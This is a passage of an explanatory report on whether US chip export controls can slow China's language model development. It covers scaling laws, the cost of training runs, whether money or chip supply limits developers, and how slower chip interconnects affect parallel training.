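# Whether chip export controls can slow a rival's language model development

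## What is being restricted, and what it would mean to slow a rival

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or know-how out of a country. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. To ship one of these chips to a Chinese buyer, a company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules and can refuse the license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), American officials have said they aim to sustain the US lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive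 capabilities.

Whether the controls can slow China's development of language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends first on why those models need so many chips.

### How a language model uses chips

A language model is a neural network that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer then refines the model in post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems.

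"Compute" means both an amount of calculation and the capacity to do it. The amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the past few years, does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second when it runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. At that rate, one H100 would take almost 8,000 years to finish such a run, and a hundred thousand would take about a month if they could work together.

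A government can restrict memory and interconnect as well as the AI chip itself. The chip performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, but it sits idle whenever the numbers don't arrive in time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor, holds the model's parameters and delivers them quickly. The interconnect carries data between chips, both within a server and between servers. A model with 280 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 560 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers have to split the model across several chips that pass intermediate results back and forth. Chips that work on different batches of text also have to pool their corrections to the parameters before the next step. If the links are slow, a cluster of fast chips spends much of its time waiting for data.

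Running one copy of a finished model, which is called inference, takes far less compute than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a few dozen chips may be enough. But a popular model runs in many copies at once, and Amazon's cloud division has put inference at 90 percent of its machine learning workload. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, instead spend most of their compute budget on research and development. Newer "reasoning" models need more compute for both training and inference, since they write out long intermediate steps before they answer and need extra training to do it well.

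### Why more compute has brought better models

Developers buy all this hardware because of an empirical pattern, the scaling laws. A model's average error in predicting text, its "loss", falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. The curve holds over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of the scaling laws to the fact that developers can train cheap small models to forecast how an expensive large one will turn out.

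The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size and the third the penalty for limited training data; A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. As a rule of thumb, training compute C is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. Earlier work had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed C requires parameters and tokens to grow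 in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, with about the same training compute, near 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

If a developer divides compute in this best way, both penalty terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Every tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, and each such step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. For export controls, the ratio between two countries' compute thus matters more than the absolute difference. Compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a rival whose supply of compute stays flat falls further behind every year.

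Loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token, but buyers care about how well the model performs tasks. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on a particular task can jump suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from the same problem. It calls scaling one of the most robust empirical laws in machine learning, yet the older laws don't tell a developer with a fixed compute budget what performance to expect on real tasks. The curves are also only empirical regularities, and no theorem guarantees that they continue at untested scales.

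### Why the supply chain gives the United States a lever

AI also depends on data and algorithms, but governments have restricted chips because they are much easier to withhold. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI and several universities and research institutes, give four reasons why.

- Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling, and occupies an industrial building that took permits and a power contract to put up.
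- Chips are excludable: whoever holds one can keep others from using it. An algorithm, once public, is anyone's to copy. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips, and each type has measurable specifications such as operations per second, memory bandwidth and the speed of its links, so a rule can set a threshold.
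- Very few companies make the things. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market in data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did about 90 percent of the world's contract chipmaking at the most advanced levels, and Samsung did the rest. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, and took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

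The United States can control some chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claim authority over some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. This gives the rule broad reach in advanced chipmaking. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei, to which sales require a license. Even so, the controls work best when allies cooperate. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own.

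Each of the four properties has a weakness. A satellite photograph of a data center does not reveal whether the machines inside are training a language model or processing payroll. Once a chip has crossed the border, its new owner decides who can use it. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country without ever possessing them. BIS addressed that gap only with a rule in force since November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Sastry and colleagues present the export controls as proof that governments already use compute as a policy tool, but expressly decline to endorse them as wise or effective.

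### Two conclusions from the same strain

Arguments that the controls will work often start from the difficulty of scaling. A frontier training run already costs around $500 million in compute, and the more chips a run uses, the more data has to cross the links between them. A developer denied the best chips must buy a larger number of worse ones, which costs more and adds traffic to the links. If it can buy good chips but only with slow links, a large cluster performs below the combined capacity of its chips. On this view, restricting either chips or links should hurt developers because they already have little slack.

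But the same strain can also support the opposite conclusion. If scaling is coming to an end anyway, the leader's extra compute will soon improve its models very little, and a rival with a fraction of the chips will reach nearly the same level a bit later. Such doubts are older than the controls. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University asked how much longer computing power could drive AI progress. More recently, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a sign that further scaling may not always justify its cost.

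The two arguments differ on what limits developers. Compute may be hard to get but still useful to anyone who can obtain more, or more compute may hardly help. Denying a rival chips would be pointless only in the second case, and only if returns fell off in every use of compute at once, which is a hard condition to meet. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each answer, and both require chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites analyses in which compute per frontier model keeps growing at its current pace until about 2030 without running out of chips or power, provided investors keep funding it. If those analyses are right, the leader is less constrained than the first argument implies, but a rival cut off from the supply would still fall behind at least as fast as it would if the leader were struggling to scale.

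*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) assessed the October 2022 controls three months after they began, as a possible way to keep capable language models from propagandists. It said the controls could slow the growth of computing power in China and so meaningfully affect future models there. It added that enforcement would have to deal with stockpiles and re-exports through other countries, and that the controls might spur governments to make more chips at home. It called export controls on hardware "a blunt instrument", with wide effects on trade and on industries unrelated to AI, and warned that governments, often the most effective propagandists, could plausibly get around them.

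That warning needs care when applied to a race between countries. A propagandist needs only one model that is good enough. Goldstein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could train a model 200 times larger than the largest of the day on less than 0.5 percent of the world's cloud computing resources. A state could get that much computing power by evading the controls on a small scale. Keeping up with a leader that multiplies its compute every year is a different task, as is serving a model to hundreds of millions of people.

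### What "slow" can mean

People who argue about whether the controls "work" often have different standards in mind. There are at least four, and a control may fail by one and succeed by another.

In the simplest sense, slowing a rival means making it reach a given capability later. For example, the controls might mean that China builds a model that can do a programmer's full day of work unaided six months later than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe this delay directly, because measuring it requires a comparison with a China that could buy chips freely. The visible lag between American and Chinese models is a different measure. Part of that lag might have existed without controls, and a short lag is compatible with a real delay if China would otherwise have been level or ahead.

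Export controls can also make a model more expensive without delaying it. The rival pays for more chips, more electricity and more engineering time to get poor hardware to work well. A government that regards AI as a national priority may cover the extra cost to keep development on schedule, but it then can't spend that money on anything else.

Chip controls can also reduce how many copies of a model a rival can run. Training and inference draw on the same stock of chips, so a country might train an excellent model and then lack the capacity to offer it widely, or to run the experiments that lead to the next one. If the concern is the rival's economic or military power, this could matter more than when the model is released.

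In the strongest sense, slowing a rival means limiting the size of its training runs for as long as the restriction holds. Under the formula above, a limit on compute sets a minimum loss. That minimum falls over time because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of two to six a year according to estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore only delays the rival in reaching any one capability. It is a lasting limit only relative to a frontier that keeps advancing.

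The official aim of slowing China's "competitive capabilities" fits all four. Most of the available measurements concern the first.

To estimate a delay, an analyst first has to establish what limits large training runs (money, the supply of chips or the links between them). The analyst then checks which of these the rules restrict and how well restricted chips still train models. The next step is to estimate how much compute China can get by any route, including smuggling and rental, and to allow for progress that needs few chips. The analyst can then convert the remaining shortage into months of delay, compare that with the measured gap between the two countries' models, and weigh the delay against whatever the controls provoke in response.

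## Estimating what frontier training costs and whether money is the limit

A January 2022 Georgetown study estimated when AI developers would run out of money or chips. Its method is still useful, and we can now see where the forecast went wrong.

### A trend that would have swallowed the US economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) starts from OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. That pace seemed to roughly hold until GPT-3 in 2020. The paper measures compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. At Google's rental price for its own AI chip, the TPU v3, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, assuming the chip always ran at its advertised maximum speed.

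On those terms GPT-3, at roughly 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, cost $1.65 million. (Real chips never run at their maximum, and the two researchers thought $4.6 million nearer the truth.) The trend line itself stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, or about $450 million for a single model. From there the cost after t months is

cost = $450 million × 2^(t/3.4)

On this trend line, the cost of a training run would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022 and the $13 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. In October 2024 it would pass the yearly cost of the Apollo program, which is about $450 billion at the same share of today's economy. By June 2026, after fifteen or sixteen doublings, one training run would cost more than US GDP.

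Falling computing prices barely delay the GDP date. It moves to November 2026 if prices halve every four years, and to May 2027 if they halve every two years. Because compute doubles every 3.4 months, halving the price offsets only 3.4 months of growth.

The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year, and that each chip lasted three years and could sustain 1.63 × 10^14 operations per second. Three years' worth of chips, each running for three years, would perform about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The trend line reaches that figure in December 2025, when training one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for the chips' whole working lives. Having ten times as many chips would delay that date by only a year. They also identified a third obstacle, the traffic between chips, and concluded that the trend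 would break within two or three years if it hadn't already. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms, so they advised governments to develop talent and not simply outspend rivals on computing power.

### What happened instead

Frontier training compute is growing more slowly than it used to. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute multiplies about 3,000 times in five years, compared with about 200,000 times at the old rate. Training costs have risen less than compute, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. (Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the reported 3.5.)

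The largest training run on public record by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The old trend line passed that size in the autumn of 2022, but Grok 4 didn't come out until July 2025. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day it would have cost $2.6 billion, whereas frontier runs have cost about $500 million. No model came close to using all the world's chips, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. If they could all have worked together at 40 percent of peak speed, they would have trained Grok 4 in less than a day.

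Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last and that growth would slow rather than stop. If anything, they overestimated the chip supply, since those 16 million H100-equivalents deliver less than 40 percent of the capacity they had allowed for. A model on the old trend would have exhausted the supply several months before the date they projected.

*AI and Compute* misjudged what would come next. Compute remained the industry's main strategy, and companies found money for it on a scale the paper had treated as absurd. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP, compared with 2.2 percent for Apollo. The comparison is loose, since Apollo was one program and the trillion covers the whole industry's data centers, most of which never train a frontier model. Still, it shows that assumptions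 about what would be too expensive for anyone to pay were a poor guide to when growth would slow.

Lohn's later paper, *Scaling AI* (2023), raises a different concern, that extra compute would stop being worth its price. It converts OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems into dollars. A model that cost $10 million to train would solve about 64 percent of the problems, and a $100 million model about 74 percent. By extrapolation, a $1 billion model would solve about 80 percent and a $1 trillion model only 91 percent. Yet clever adaptations of GPT-4 had already reached 94.4 percent. Lohn also found that a bent line fitted the growth of training compute better than a straight one, and he took OpenAI's statement that it was not training a GPT-5 as a further sign of waning interest in scaling up.

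Benchmark gains from additional spending did slow, but developers' willingness to spend recovered. Part of the slowdown comes from the tests themselves, since gains on a test capped at 100 percent have to shrink as scores rise, while customers can always move on to harder work. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). With revenue growth like that, a developer will keep paying for small improvements.

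The 2022 method is still useful with current numbers. If a single run costs $500 million in 2026 and the cost multiplies by 3.5 every year, it will exceed US GDP in just under nine years. So the present trend must also break, probably well before 2035, though it leaves far more room for growth than the old one did.

A single training run is also a small part of a developer's spending. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a hundred times the cost of a $500 million run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The companies that own most of the data centers spend even more. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their own forecasts for the year and gets $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at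 Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. These figures include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, but AI accounts for the growth. In the third quarter, the four companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier.

### How fast clusters can grow

A budget becomes compute only when somebody installs the chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give the fullest history of how fast that happens. They searched the web in successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, checked the candidates by hand, and added company announcements and existing supercomputer rankings. They found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it started up. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten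 by performance.

The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. On a logarithmic scale, half of that growth came from using more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from using better ones. Each year, hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 and power use doubled. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts. The compute used in training runs could grow faster than system performance because developers also made the runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

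The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. These gaps matter less for the trend among the largest systems, which are hard to hide. Those systems have since grown faster than projected. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system in June 2026 would equal 500,000 H100s, but according to Epoch AI, the largest site in late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, already had the equivalent of about 760,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.5 million, more than the one million projected for June 2027. The two counts convert chips into H100s slightly differently, and several of the same people worked on both, so this isn't a fully independent check. The cost projection was more accurate. It implied $25 billion of hardware and about $10 billion of buildings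 for a one-gigawatt system, close to the $38 billion that Epoch AI now gives for a typical site of that size.

Growth at the top has thus run ahead of the 2019–2025 trend, which is awkward for an argument that Epoch AI made from data up to mid-2025. Investors, it ran, won't commit a thousand times more money in one go. They will pay for a step up, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next step. But each step takes longer than the last, because larger sums run into slower kinds of construction:

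| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip plant | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

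On average, every tenfold increase adds about a year. A simple extrapolation had put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, and the delays push it to about 2035. According to the essay, the effect might be only half as large, and training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers shifted compute to them from other work. xAI had also shown that a cluster can be built quickly when it finished Colossus in 122 days.

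The lead times look right, since gigawatt sites now take about two years to build. In mid-2026 Epoch AI also expected no site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, a gap of fifteen months, although the size of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. But the leading developers haven't slowed their spending. OpenAI's $50 billion is triple what it spent in 2025, while the essay had assumed that spending would grow about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

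These developers have expanded their compute faster than new capacity was built because they were taking over capacity that already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a combined 20 percent share quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Developers have also increased training compute by lengthening their runs, but runs longer than nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that limit around 2027. Lead times for new capacity therefore seem likely to limit growth late in the decade rather than now.

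### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

Suppose a developer has a budget B, a unit of compute costs p, and the most it can obtain at that price is Q. It then gets

C = min(B/p, Q)

Money is the limit if B/p is smaller than Q, because another dollar then buys more compute. If Q is smaller, the extra dollar goes unspent or goes toward outbidding another buyer. Nobody outside the company can see B or Q directly, but the two cases produce different evidence.

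Rental prices are the easiest sign to read of whether money or chips are the limit. Rents fall when buyers lack money and chips sit idle, and rise when chips are short, even though each new generation is cheaper to run per operation. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026. Unspent budgets are another sign of short supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also found that demand for compute exceeded supply, with capital spending near $700 billion.

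Lenders have also been willing to finance infrastructure that costs several times an AI developer's annual revenue. In November 2025 Anthropic, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, announced that it would put $50 billion into American infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly that much in loans. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centers. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of that guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is also last in line for repayment.

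Some in the industry see capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. The Information described it that way when introducing a discussion among executives of three companies that rent out AI chips, and cited an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Companies like these have to borrow before they can build, so a shortage of capital would affect them first. The largest technology companies are also using up their own cash. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow (what remains after investment) had already fallen to $1.2 billion over twelve months, from about $26 billion a year before, according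 to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports.

For the leading American developers in 2026, prices and late deliveries are better evidence of what limits training than the cash figures are, and they suggest the limit is supply. The cash figures show that money is a limit the developers are approaching. Once they have absorbed the spare capacity, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which no lender could support unless AI were already speeding up the whole economy. The answer also depends on the time allowed, because more money can't increase this quarter's supply of chips but can pay for new chip plants over four or five years.

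### A control as a higher price, and as a cap

An export control can affect either side of that formula. If it makes a restricted developer pay k times as much for each useful FLOP, a fixed budget buys 1/k as much compute.

The factor k is smaller than the markup on chips alone, because chips are only part of the bill. Servers make up about 60 percent of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data center, by Epoch AI's estimate. Imagine, then, that $500 million pays for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on unrestricted hardware, with $300 million going to servers and $200 million to everything else. Now let the restriction triple the server cost of each useful FLOP, whether because middlemen take a cut or because the permitted chips are slower. If the other costs stay the same,

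k = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

and the same $500 million buys 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Inferior chips usually need more electricity and floor space as well. If those double for each FLOP, k becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 and the run shrinks to 1.9 × 10^26.

The developer could still train the original model by spending $1.3 billion. That increase is painful, but it is smaller than the 3.5-fold increase frontier developers absorb in an ordinary year. A control that only raises prices therefore acts like a tax, and it stops a rival only when the rival or its government declines to pay.

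Suppose instead that a cap limits the same developer to 10^26 FLOP from all sources. At k = 2.6, reaching the cap costs $260 million, and the other $240 million buys no compute. With ten times the budget, the developer would still get only 10^26 FLOP. The cap can look like a price rise to a single company, since it can outbid other domestic developers for chips already in the country. Across the country as a whole, subsidies then mostly raise the price of those chips and move them from one developer to another.

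Actual controls fall between the two, with k rising as the buyer wants more chips. A buyer may be able to get a few thousand at a modest premium from a stockpile or a smuggler, but may be unable to get a million at any price. Pilz and colleagues describe both effects in China, where limited access to AI chips makes large clusters more expensive and also reduces their number. Spending on domestic chip plants could eventually lift the cap, but the lead time of four to five years for a new plant assumes the builder can order the best machines. Chinese chipmakers can neither make nor import some of the most important ones.

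### American and Chinese budgets

China's AI companies have far less to spend. Alibaba, which runs one of the country's largest cloud businesses, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon plans to spend four times that in 2026. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The gap is similar for individual sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

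An analyst who compares the two countries' compute and attributes the entire ratio to export controls will overstate their effect, because budgets also differ. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's budget and faces k = 2.6. It can buy one twenty-sixth as much compute. Without the controls it could still buy only a tenth as much, so most of the gap in this example comes from the budget.

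The budgets may be small because of the controls, though. A company that can't obtain a million chips has no reason to raise the money for them, and one that lacks the capacity to serve customers will earn less. Revenue is also a weak measure of what a company could raise, as Anthropic's $50 billion program showed, and Alibaba has large businesses besides AI. Chinese companies would spend little whether they were short of money or short of chips. The prices they pay for the chips they do get are better evidence of which shortage limits them, because a buyer whose only problem is a small budget has no reason to pay well above the American price.

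## Calculating when the links between chips limit training

Slow links can hold back even a developer with enough money and chips. The size of the effect depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia trained in 2021, is a useful first example because its developers described the setup in detail. Each parameter took up 20 bytes of memory during training, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022). Those bytes hold the parameter itself, its latest correction (the gradient) and some running averages. The total is 10.6 terabytes. The developers used A100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, so one copy of the model needed at least 133 chips. They used 280 for each copy.

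Within each copy, the team first split each of the model's layers across the eight chips in a server, a method called tensor parallelism. A layer multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by large tables of parameters, and each chip holds one slice of those tables. Each chip therefore computes only part of the answer, and all eight must add their parts together before the next calculation can start. The chips do this several times per layer for every token.

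The team also split the model's layers across different servers, which is called pipeline parallelism. Megatron-Turing's 105 layers formed 35 stages of three layers each. Each stage sends only its output to the next, so the traffic is light, but the last server is idle until the first piece of text reaches it. If the developer cuts each batch (the text processed between parameter updates) into m pieces and sends them through p stages, the chips are busy for m/(m + p − 1) of the time.

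Data parallelism repeats the whole 280-chip arrangement and gives each copy different text. The copies exchange data only at the end of each batch, when they average their gradients. The cluster had 4,480 chips, enough for sixteen copies. Smith and colleagues published timings for eight, ten and twelve copies.

The three methods send very different amounts of data between chips. With eight copies, the model's dimensions imply that each chip sent at least 420 gigabytes per batch for tensor parallelism and less than 7 gigabytes to average gradients. An A100 can send about 300 gigabytes per second (GB/s) inside a server, but the network between servers gave each chip only 25 GB/s. The tensor traffic therefore took about 1.4 seconds of each 60-second batch inside the server, and would have taken 17 seconds over the network. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server so that the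 heaviest traffic uses the fastest links.

Many newer models need a fourth method, expert parallelism. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so each token's numbers have to travel to the chosen experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. The developer can't know in advance which experts will be chosen, so some chips may be overloaded while others wait.

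Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, is a practical example of this. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, using 23 billion of them for each token (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Training runs on eleven racks of 72 Nvidia chips, 792 in all (Huxiu, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026). The team had to write its own code for expert parallelism because its software framework had no mature version for Nvidia chips. It also limited training texts to about 4,000 tokens to even out the load, but overloaded experts still skip about 3 percent of the tokens.

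### One layer on eight chips

The effect of a slower link is easiest to see in a single layer. In GPT-3, each layer has width d = 12,288, meaning that 12,288 numbers represent each token. A standard layer of that width has about 12d² parameters, or 1.8 billion. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Split across eight chips, that is 4.5 × 10^8 FLOP per chip.

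In the forward pass, the chips have to combine their partial results twice per layer. Adding up one number held in parts on n chips, and giving every chip the total, takes at least 2(n − 1) messages: n − 1 to collect the parts and n − 1 to pass on the result. The average chip sends 2(n − 1)/n of them, or 1.75 when n is 8. At two bytes per number, each chip sends

2 × 1.75 × 12,288 × 2 = 86,016 bytes per token.

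An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at this precision. We assume that its links inside the server carry 450 GB/s each way, and compare it with a version cut to 200 GB/s each way. The cut version's total of 400 GB/s is under the 600 GB/s threshold in the first US rule. The last column of the table shows times for the same traffic over a typical network between H100 servers. All times are in microseconds per token.

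| | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Forward pass, sending | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| Forward pass, total | 0.65 | 0.89 | 2.18 |
| Both passes, total | 1.76 | 2.23 | 4.81 |
| Both passes, with perfect overlap | 1.37 | 1.37 | 3.44 |

The cut link makes the forward pass 37 percent slower. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass but about the same traffic, so the two passes together are 27 percent slower.

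These figures assume that the chip computes at peak speed and the links run at their rated speed. If the arithmetic ran at 60 percent of peak, the penalty would be 18 percent, because each step would take longer and the wait would be a smaller share of it. Some switches add up the numbers as they pass data through the network, which roughly halves the traffic. At peak speed, that alone would reduce the penalty to 15 percent. Links slower than their rated speed would raise the penalty. The calculation also leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another inside the layer, which is usually a small part of the work, and the fixed delay before each exchange. That delay is around 10 microseconds inside a server, which hardly matters when the chips process thousands of tokens at once.

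The developer can also overlap communication with computation, so that the chips work on one half of the text while the results for the other half are in transit. With perfect overlap, the slower of the two activities determines the total time, and the 200 GB/s link does not slow training. Real overlap is imperfect, so under these assumptions the penalty is between zero and 27 percent.

How close a developer is to trouble depends on how much arithmetic the layer provides for each byte sent. In the forward pass this is

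24d²/n ÷ 8d(n − 1)/n = 3d/(n − 1) FLOP per byte,

or about 5,270 in the example. An H100 at peak speed does 2,200 FLOP in the time its full link takes to send one byte, and 4,950 in the time the cut link takes. Both figures are below 5,270, so both links can keep up, the cut one only just. Split the same layer over sixteen chips and the arithmetic per byte falls to about 2,460, which is still enough for the full link but only half of what the cut link needs. Halving the link speed thus roughly halves the number of chips over which a developer can efficiently split a layer. Wider layers relax the limit, since the arithmetic grows with the square of the width and the traffic only in proportion to it.

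### Why larger clusters have more trouble

If a developer could enlarge the batch along with the cluster, every chip would keep the same amount of work and the links would be no more of a problem than before. A larger batch averages the gradient over more text and so gives a more accurate correction. But once the correction is accurate enough, more text hardly improves it. A common approximation for the improvement from one update is

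improvement = maximum / (1 + s/b)

where b is the batch size in tokens and s is the "noise scale", which grows as the model gets better. A batch of size s achieves half the maximum. Doubling it achieves two-thirds, which is twice the work for a third more progress.

Beyond that point, adding chips mostly gives each chip less work per batch. Smith and colleagues kept the batch at 1,920 texts when they went from 2,240 chips to 3,360. With 50 percent more chips, training ran only 35 percent faster, and the speed of each chip fell from 126 to 113 trillion FLOP per second. If the pieces in the pipeline were single texts, more than half of that drop in speed came from servers waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty. They spent more of their time waiting because each copy of the model had 160 texts to process instead of 240.

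The effect becomes severe if Megatron-Turing's batch of 3.9 million tokens is spread over a million chips. There would be about 3,570 copies of the model, each processing 1,100 tokens per batch, little more than half of one training text. The arithmetic would take 0.13 seconds if the chips kept their speed. Averaging the gradients would take about 0.3 seconds, because each copy has to send as much data as before, however little text it processes. Overlapping the two steps couldn't eliminate the delay, because the averaging would take longer than the arithmetic.

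Batches have grown since then. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 63 million tokens per batch, sixteen times as many. The main uncertainty in forecasts of the limit is how far batches can keep growing.

### The limits forecast in 2024

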